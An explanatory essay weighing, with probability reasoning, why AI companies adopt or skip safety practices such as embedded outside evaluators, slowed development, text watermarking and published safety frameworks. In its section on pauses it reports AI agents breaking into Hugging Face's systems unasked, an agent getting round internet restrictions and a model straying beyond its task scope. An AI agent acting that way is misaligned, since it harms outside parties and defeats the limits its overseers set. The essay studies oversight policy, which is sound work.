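Most tests will make one explanation more likely without proving it. Suppose we initially think a practice is equally likely to be missing because bargaining failed or because the practice costs too much. Before looking at what companies have said, we estimate a 60% chance that they would ask for binding rules if bargaining had failed, and a 20% chance if the practice cost too much. We then find that they have asked for binding rules.

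Imagine 100 such practices, 50 of each kind. Companies would ask for rules in 30 of the 50 cases where bargaining had failed, and in 10 of the 50 where the practice cost too much. Of the 40 requests, 30 would come from failed bargains, so the chance that bargaining failed rises from 50% to 75%. As a formula, this is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

Odds are often easier to work with. The request is three times as likely under one explanation as under the other, so it turns even odds into three to one in favor of the first.

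Anyone who would count a request for rules as evidence of failed bargaining also has to count the lack of a request as some evidence against it. Companies would not ask for rules in 20 of the 50 cases where bargaining failed and 40 of the 50 where the practice cost too much. If they had not asked, the chance that bargaining had failed would therefore have dropped from 50% to 33%, or 20 cases in 60.

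The result depends on our assumptions in several ways:

| Assumption | Chance that bargaining failed, after a request |
|---|---|
| Even odds, with chances of 60% and 20% | 75% |
| We thought at first that failed bargaining was only 10% likely | 25% |
| Companies often ask for rules to burden rivals, so the 20% becomes 40% | 60% |
| Lack of knowledge is a third, equally likely explanation, also with a 20% chance of a request | 60% |

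A test provides little evidence if its result is about equally likely under both explanations. If adoption had an 80% chance of rising after a fall in cost under one explanation and a 70% chance under the other, seeing it rise would only increase the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 53%.

Several pieces of evidence can be much stronger than one if they are independent. A second piece that was also three times as likely under failed bargaining would raise the 75% to 90%. But if five companies sign the same open letter asking for regulation, we can't count their signatures as five independent pieces of evidence, because some companies may have signed only to avoid being the one that refused.

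## Testing the explanations on outside evaluators and slower development

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, asked AI companies to adopt two safety practices. The first was to give independent evaluators continuing access to a company's systems, similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did. The second was pacing, which means slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work has time to keep up. Amodei didn't want companies to stop training models. He argued that pacing would need coordination, first between companies in democratic countries and later with authoritarian governments.

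If coordination is the main obstacle, we would expect companies to adopt embedded evaluators fairly quickly and make little progress on pacing. The efficiency explanation predicts the same result, because pacing costs far more than evaluators do. This is roughly what had happened by early December, so to tell the explanations apart, we need to look at which companies acted, when, and on what terms.

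### Outside access before July

Some outside testing was already routine. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Anthropic had shown more of its internal work to METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. In March 2026 METR reviewed another unredacted report and, according to METR's *Featured Research*, looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies supply access and free use of their models.

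Anthropic also let the evaluator METR back in after an embarrassing criticism. In May, METR (2026) said that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of flaws in a survey the report relied on. METR's staff began an 11-week assessment at the company on 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

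Anthropic therefore had nearly a year's experience of METR's reviews before it promised to embed evaluators. The promise was a smaller step than it may seem, but it also suggests that Anthropic had found the reviews worth the effort.

### The July incidents and the pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents involving its own models. Amodei acknowledged that the Hugging Face breach had hurt no one and done little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

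Both companies slowed parts of their work without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August in training its latest models for release, and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models again, after another agent got round its internet restrictions. It also shelved the next version of its Astra model. ITPro reports that this version did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

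These pauses show that a developer can slow down alone, at least briefly. But both companies had an urgent private reason to pause, because a model that attacks strangers is a legal and commercial danger to its developer. Pacing would require companies to slow down even when nothing had just gone wrong.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied to Amodei's essay by promising that OpenAI, too, would give independent evaluators "employee-like access." Elon Musk agreed with Amodei but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports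 that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could keep that pledge while giving outsiders far less access than Altman had promised.

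### What the evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work under the new arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it chose this approach because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators can examine this material and tell the public what they conclude.

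UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, at the bottom. SecureBio carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares the terms for two of them at OpenAI with METR's terms at Anthropic.

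| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Meant to be ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What it can examine | About what Anthropic's risk assessors can | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| What the company can have removed | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
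| Other limits on publishing | No prior approval needed | OpenAI must confirm what its employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

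Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

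The critics are right that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised, but the assessors did win some useful protections. Transluce will report publicly which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. These protections should at least let readers tell when an assessor didn't see enough to reach a firm conclusion.

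### Development did not slow much

On 5 November METR published the results of its 11 weeks at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate came partly from an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

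METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress. METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) described employees' claims to be 12 times as productive as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought in informal polls.

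Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but the October terms allow it to remove much less, so how it uses those narrower rights will be a better guide to the new arrangement than this report is.

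Nearly all of the progress METR measured came before Amodei's essay. The doubling therefore shows how fast Anthropic was progressing when it made the proposal, and isn't evidence that it broke a promise to slow down.

Anthropic did announce some slowing on 30 November. Besides the six-week delay to its next model, it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short and imagines that six more generations of models could reach a dangerous level of capability. On that assumption, the 14-day waits would add at most 84 days in total.

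The six-week delay is also small compared with the speed-up. If Anthropic worked at twice its old speed but stopped completely for six weeks of the year, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. Its average speed would fall from 2 to about 1.8 times the old rate. The actual effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic delayed only the first stage of training one model.

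Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, though he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. There seems to be no public record that Google, Meta or xAI had embedded outside evaluators or joined a common slowdown by early December. They may have made private arrangements, but their rivals couldn't respond to these without knowing about them.

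### The five tests

#### Easier agreement

A developer can embed evaluators without its rivals' consent, but it must agree on terms with the evaluators. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

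Negotiation may have taken time, but it probably wasn't the main obstacle. Anthropic had described its terms with METR a month before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI could have offered METR something similar, and METR has said that evaluators should ideally have access comparable to an employee's. More likely, OpenAI thought wider access would do it more harm than good, through leaks, bad publicity or evidence for lawsuits. That supports the efficiency explanation from OpenAI's point of view, but it is little evidence of whether the public would gain from wider access. Alternatively, OpenAI might have needed more time to set up secure access, in which case the terms should improve.

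Agreement on pacing became only slightly easier. The accord gave companies a reason to meet, but antitrust law still made a joint slowdown risky, and it was no easier to check whether a rival had slowed down. Amodei expected embedded evaluators to improve voluntary cooperation by letting companies verify each other's conduct, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

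The evaluators can't yet do that job. None of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. So the lack of a joint slowdown is poor evidence that the companies don't want one.

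#### A law that binds everyone

As of early December, no American federal law required either practice, so we cannot run this test yet. The accord is the nearest substitute, since the companies made the same promise on the same day. If each had been waiting only for a common starting date, we might have expected all of them to embed evaluators soon afterwards.

So far only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have done so, and both had promised to before the accord. This is evidence against the idea that a shared date is enough, but it is weak because two months is a short time, the accord didn't specifically require embedding, and Google and Meta already reported using outside testers before release.

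#### New evidence

Nobody has run a trial to test whether embedded evaluators prevent accidents. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach provides mixed evidence. Its three researchers had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

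METR has been more successful at finding out things that Anthropic's public reports left unclear. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. METR calculated from one indicator that the speed-up was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

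This is good evidence that evaluators can inform the public, though not that they make models safer. OpenAI and Anthropic expanded outside access without proof of a safety benefit, so the lack of proof probably hadn't held them back. They may still have learned from the July breach how much their own checks could miss.

Ignorance of how fast AI was improving doesn't explain the lack of pacing either. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build its own successors, yet Google kept releasing models. Anthropic mentioned its delay in its share sale prospectus on 26 October, so METR's publication in November can't have prompted the delay.

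Companies know much less about what they would gain from extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful AI from the weak models of the time. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic says the six-week delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, but that figure doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many the company would have found without the delay.

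#### Practices that benefit only their adopter

The four assessments at OpenAI differ in who gains from them. Goodfire's work mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI has promised it "deep access" to internal models and systems. A check on whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments would mostly help outsiders, and OpenAI hasn't arranged one. Both require OpenAI to host outsiders and show them secrets, so the expense of hosting can't explain why it has agreed to only one of them. However, a check on commitments carries an extra risk for OpenAI, because an unfavourable finding could end up in court.

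The pauses show a similar pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work after their own agents misbehaved. Anthropic used much of its later delay to protect its models from theft, which also protects its business. No company has announced a long delay meant mainly to give the rest of society time to prepare. We would expect this if companies weigh the costs of a delay against only the benefits to themselves.

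#### Asking for rules

Amodei wants the law to require Anthropic to wait at least four times as long as the period it has adopted voluntarily. We would expect this if he thought a longer wait was worthwhile only when rivals waited too. This is the best evidence so far that the lack of coordination matters for pacing.

Anthropic may also have the usual self-interested reasons for asking. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, argues that Anthropic's plan would shut out newcomers. Still, Anthropic has accepted some delay that no law required, which makes its request more credible than if it had only supported regulation.

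Anthropic's request for compulsory outside evaluators is harder to interpret. The company adopted evaluators on its own, so it evidently wasn't waiting for its rivals. It may want a legal requirement because that would help the public, make pacing verifiable, or impose on competitors a burden it already bears.

Zuckerberg's opposition to a slowdown fits the view that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. It would also make sense for a company that was behind and hoped to catch up, because a slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leaders more. Small oil producers had similar reasons to refuse agreements that would have benefited the oil field as a whole.

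### Politics, lawsuits and share sales

The companies were under so much pressure in the autumn of 2026 that several causes could explain the same decision. California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its assessors, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit can't explain Altman's promise two months earlier, and it probably didn't prompt the agreements, since Transluce had dated its announcement 13 November and the parties needed time to negotiate. But OpenAI may have expected legal trouble, since an official had confirmed to Reuters in September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several leading AI companies.

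The accord also came too late to explain the September promises, but it may have influenced what OpenAI did about them. OpenAI presented the four assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. The accord might have led OpenAI to do more than it otherwise would have, or it might have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

Throughout this period, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. A reputation for safety might attract investors, while a delay could reduce revenue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original training date, so nobody can independently confirm the delay. But it notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risks, which is a good reason to believe Anthropic delayed something.

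The share price is weak evidence of what the delay cost. It rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds were due to buy the shares that day. Investors had also been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for more than a month, so the price should already have reflected much of its cost.

Comparing companies helps only a little. All six companies signed the same accord, but only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have embedded evaluators. Both had also made public promises, suffered widely reported incidents and planned to sell shares. Meta had an incident too, according to ITPro, so an incident alone is apparently not enough to make a company embed evaluators. Because the two known adopters had so much in common, we can't tell which pressure mattered most.

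### What each explanation leaves unexplained

Defenders of the efficiency explanation have to admit that hosting embedded evaluators takes few resources. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, plus about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. If the drawbacks for OpenAI outweigh the benefits, the main drawback must be what the evaluators might reveal, and Anthropic accepted much of that risk just before selling shares. The defenders have a stronger argument about slower development, because nobody has shown that the benefits of a long delay exceed its costs, and Amodei himself thinks the case for one was weak until recently.

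There is no public record of AI companies negotiating a slowdown and failing to divide the burden, which weakens the case for blaming failed bargaining. Disagreements between rivals also don't explain the weak terms of OpenAI's assessments, since OpenAI could have granted better ones by itself. Bargaining may still be the main obstacle to slower development, but the companies would first have to discuss a specific proposal.

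The idea that companies wait for their rivals doesn't explain why Anthropic moved first on both outside evaluators and the six-week delay. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's use of evaluators is some evidence that one company's example can influence another. But OpenAI then adopted a weaker version, and no competitor is known to have matched the delay. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company that waited alone for a year would probably lose its lead.

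If a lack of information is the main problem, it must also explain why the companies with the best data on accelerating AI kept developing it so quickly. They may not know how useful extra time would be, and Anthropic could help settle this without revealing how it trains its models. METR's staff could compare the security issues that Anthropic fixed during the six weeks with those it fixed in an ordinary six weeks, and publish how many were serious. Other developers could then better judge whether a similar delay would be worthwhile.

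## Testing the explanations on practices that became law

The companies in the previous section could choose whether to host evaluators or slow down. Two other practices, watermarking AI-written text and publishing a safety framework, were voluntary at first but are now required by law. We can therefore see whether companies comply willingly once the law also applies to their rivals, or do as little as they can.

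### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives several candidates a probability, and a random number settles the choice. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that watermarking changes only the source of the randomness, which becomes a secret key combined with the few preceding words. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can work out which words the watermark favoured and check whether the text contains suspiciously many of them.

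In a simplified version, suppose the key favours half of the possible words at every point. Text from any other source will then contain a favoured word about half the time, by luck. Suppose also that the model has a free choice at one point in five, and always picks a favoured word there. Elsewhere only one word will do, and half the time it happens to be a favoured one. The overall share of favoured words is

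0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

To wrongly flag only about 1% of ordinary 100-word passages, a detector must flag only those with at least 62 favoured words. Watermarked passages of that length average 60, so it catches only about 38% of them. For 400-word passages, the threshold is 224 and watermarked text averages 240, so the detector catches about 95%. The signal is also weaker in mathematics and computer code, where the model has fewer free choices.

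Xiang Li, who helped develop OpenAI's watermark, told Desmarais in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that changing one word can disrupt the signal at several positions, because the watermark depends on the preceding tokens. If the signal at each position depends on that word and the four before it, changing 10% of the words at random leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the positions intact, and changing 25% leaves 24%.

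### The tool OpenAI didn't release

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes one insider from the report as saying, "It's just a matter of pressing a button." The tool was 99.9% effective according to internal documents, Search Engine Journal reported. Columbia Journalism Review recalled that OpenAI and Google had promised the White House in 2023 to develop ways to tell users when content was AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system".

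OpenAI had run two surveys in April 2023. In the first, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one, according to the *Journal* report that Willison (2024) quotes. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such a tool to lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. (Digital Trends described these users as willing to drop ChatGPT for another model, which is a stronger claim.)

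The second survey is good evidence that OpenAI had reason to fear adding a watermark when its rivals had none. A law requiring every chatbot to watermark its text would remove the reason to switch to a rival, but some people might still use AI less. A student who hands in essays written by ChatGPT, for example, would still dislike the watermark.

OpenAI gave other reasons, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*. The company said the watermark coped well with paraphrasing, but that people could easily defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that watermarking could disproportionately affect some groups, such as people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

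Google adopted watermarking without a law requiring it. It tested its SynthID method by watermarking some of the answers its Gemini chatbot gave to real users, and found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers. It published the method in 2024, and has since put it into Gemini's regular service and released the text version for others to use, according to InfoQ (2026). So at least one large developer could bear the risk of moving first, although Google makes most of its money from other products and had less to lose than OpenAI if some chatbot users left.

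### The European and Californian marking laws

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). A voluntary code of practice published in June describes how to comply and has about 190 signatories, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

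California's AI Transparency Act is less useful for this test because its marking duty covers images, video and audio but not text. The act was due to take effect in January 2026, but a 2025 law delayed it to 2 August 2026. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that the United States has no federal watermarking requirement.

| Developer | Text watermark before the EU duty | Position on 2 December 2026 |
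|---|---|---|
| Google | Used in Gemini | Used in Gemini |
| Anthropic | None announced | On new models worldwide since August, with older ones to follow |
| OpenAI | Built but not released | On ChatGPT in the EU since November, and optional for business customers elsewhere who build on its models |

The details for Anthropic and OpenAI come mostly from Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*, which cites *Le Monde* for OpenAI's November start. Meta and Mistral have signed the code, but it isn't clear whether they watermark their text yet.

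Adoption rose, and the law was clearly the main reason. Anthropic said it was watermarking text to comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presented the company's plan as a response to the Act.

### Where OpenAI left the watermark off

OpenAI offers the same watermark everywhere but turns it on by default only in the EU. Development costs can't explain this, because OpenAI has already paid them. The watermark should also cost little to run, since Anthropic says its own needs no extra tokens and hardly affects speed.

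Google and Anthropic were both already using a watermark in the autumn, so OpenAI could have turned its own on worldwide then if it had been waiting only for its main rivals. It didn't, which suggests that it still thinks a watermark would do it more harm than good where no law requires one. OpenAI could answer that some competitors still leave their text unmarked. It also said that starting in one region gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" (reported in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

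Anthropic said it applies its watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region, though it is still looking at other approaches. The worldwide watermark is therefore weaker evidence of the more willing kind of compliance than it looks. If Anthropic finds a durable way to limit the watermark by region and still keeps it on everywhere, that will be better evidence that it values the practice.

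Signing the code also does not show that companies wanted the law. The AI Act would have bound them anyway, so their signatures are better evidence of how they chose to comply. OpenAI was lukewarm in its own statement, calling text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

### Did users leave?

Claude's new models carried a watermark worldwide before ChatGPT carried one anywhere, which is nearly the situation OpenAI had asked its users about. Some customers objected, and within two weeks of the announcement dozens of people said online that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Mynavi News' *Claude「不可視のウオーターマーク」に利用者反発、解約報告も* (2026). Several worried that clients would find a watermark on work they had written themselves and only asked Claude to correct.

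Anthropic said it had seen no statistically significant rise in cancellations (Shah, 2026, *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions*). This suggests that the 2023 survey overstated the danger, as surveys about hypothetical choices often do. But Anthropic was reporting on its own business within days of the announcement, when few customers could have used a watermarked model for long. Some customers may also have stayed because they expected other chatbots to adopt watermarks.

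OpenAI could now test whether the watermark drives customers away by comparing ChatGPT use in the EU before and after November with the change elsewhere over the same months. If use held up equally well in both places, fear of losing customers would be a poor reason to leave the watermark off outside the EU.

### A watermark that few people can check

Nobody has set a clear legal benchmark for how well a text watermark must work, according to Desmarais. The AI Act requires only that marking be as effective and reliable as the technology allows.

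OpenAI has published detection rates for textGrain, its watermark, with a detector designed to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. In a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25% cut it to 17%. These figures look much worse than the 99.9% in OpenAI's earlier documents, though the conditions may have been very different. But outsiders can now see some test results, which they couldn't in 2024.

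Suppose a university checks 1,000 short essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. The detector will wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900. If the students who used ChatGPT don't edit their essays, it will catch about 92 of them. If they replace a quarter of the words, it will catch about 17, and roughly one in three of the students it flags will be innocent.

OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its detector because, it says, the tool can miss watermarks and produce false positives. The example shows why this restriction is sensible, but it also prevents most teachers and newspapers from checking a text for the watermark. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection tool, but it had not yet released one. So far, the companies have done much more to watermark text than to help the public detect the watermarks.

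Enforcement may be light at first. Sweden's telecommunications regulator is assigned to check the marking only until 31 December 2026. According to Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026), the instructions for the agency that will replace the regulator don't mention supervision under the AI Act.

Anthropic does more than the law requires in one respect. The AI Act exempts text that a model has only proofread, but Claude's watermark can also mark Claude's corrections to such text (Stan, 2026, *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*). A few corrected commas will rarely leave a detectable signal, but a heavily edited report might. This extra marking adds to users' worries without obviously helping anyone else.

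### Published safety frameworks

Safety frameworks, the companies' own plans for managing risk, spread before any law required them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. Missing the deadline carried no penalty. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published a framework by March 2025.

| Date | Companies with a published framework | New since the previous date |
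|---|---|---|
| Just before the Seoul summit | 3 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| March 2025 | 12 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

xAI's was still a draft. The eight without one included Mistral, IBM and Samsung.

A shared deadline may therefore have been enough to get nine companies to publish their frameworks, as we would expect if they had been waiting for each other. They may also have published because a framework takes little work to write and looks good to governments. The other eight published nothing, which shows that a company can break a voluntary promise with little consequence.

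California's SB 53 made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers from 1 January 2026. They must write, publish and comply with one, and review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the companies likely to meet both conditions had already published a framework, so the law had little room to raise the number of companies with one. There seems to be no independent company-by-company count since the law took effect.

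California's SB 53 illustrates the problem of laws that follow adoption. Politicians could agree on it partly because it required something that the leading companies already did. The legislature had passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch", and the state Senate passed an earlier version of it by 37 votes to 0.

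In July 2025 the EU published a separate code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, though they don't always have to publish it. Mistral signed, which committed it to writing the framework it had failed to publish after Seoul. Meta had already published a framework voluntarily, but it refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty. Its refusal shows that a company can object to a rule without objecting to the practice it requires.

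### Keeping a promise you can rewrite

SB 53 adds to the Seoul promises by letting California's Attorney General seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework. But the company still writes the framework, and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back inadequately protected models. The law could even encourage vaguer frameworks, since a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

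Formal compliance can also hide serious problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that critical safety issues persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance procedures. An AI company could publish a framework every year without changing how it tests its models. To detect this, somebody would have to look for decisions the framework had changed, such as a delayed release.

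The AI Office has at least questioned what some frameworks say. It told signatories that clauses relaxing safeguards when rivals are careless could apply only in exceptional circumstances, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

The companies' behaviour shows little sign of the feared costs of SB 53. Brookings reports that some observers thought developers might keep their models or revenue just below the law's thresholds. The leading companies were never very likely to do this, because they would have lost far more in sales than a framework costs to write. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, arguing that competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back on their safety disclosures. We would expect this from a company that wanted its rivals bound, but Anthropic also knew that the law would require little that it wasn't already doing.

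### Obeying a wasteful law

Companies comply with a law when that is cheaper than breaking it, whether or not the practice it requires does any good. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for not marking its content. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. If it thinks ignoring the law carries a 10% chance of the maximum fine, it will spend up to $60 million to comply.

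Compliance with a law doesn't show whether the practice it requires is worth the cost. Suppose a law makes 20 developers each spend $2 million a year on a safety practice, and all of them comply. If the practice prevents $1 million of harm a year at each company, the world is $20 million a year worse off. If it prevents $5 million at each, the world is $60 million a year better off.

Text watermarking probably costs developers very little, so it wouldn't have to prevent much fraud or cheating to be worthwhile. But its greatest harm may be to people wrongly accused of using AI. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much harm text watermarks prevent or how many false accusations they cause.

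Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which an American court had better figures. The court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not equipping the tug with a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't have one. It compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo that had been lost without one, rather than relying on what other owners did.
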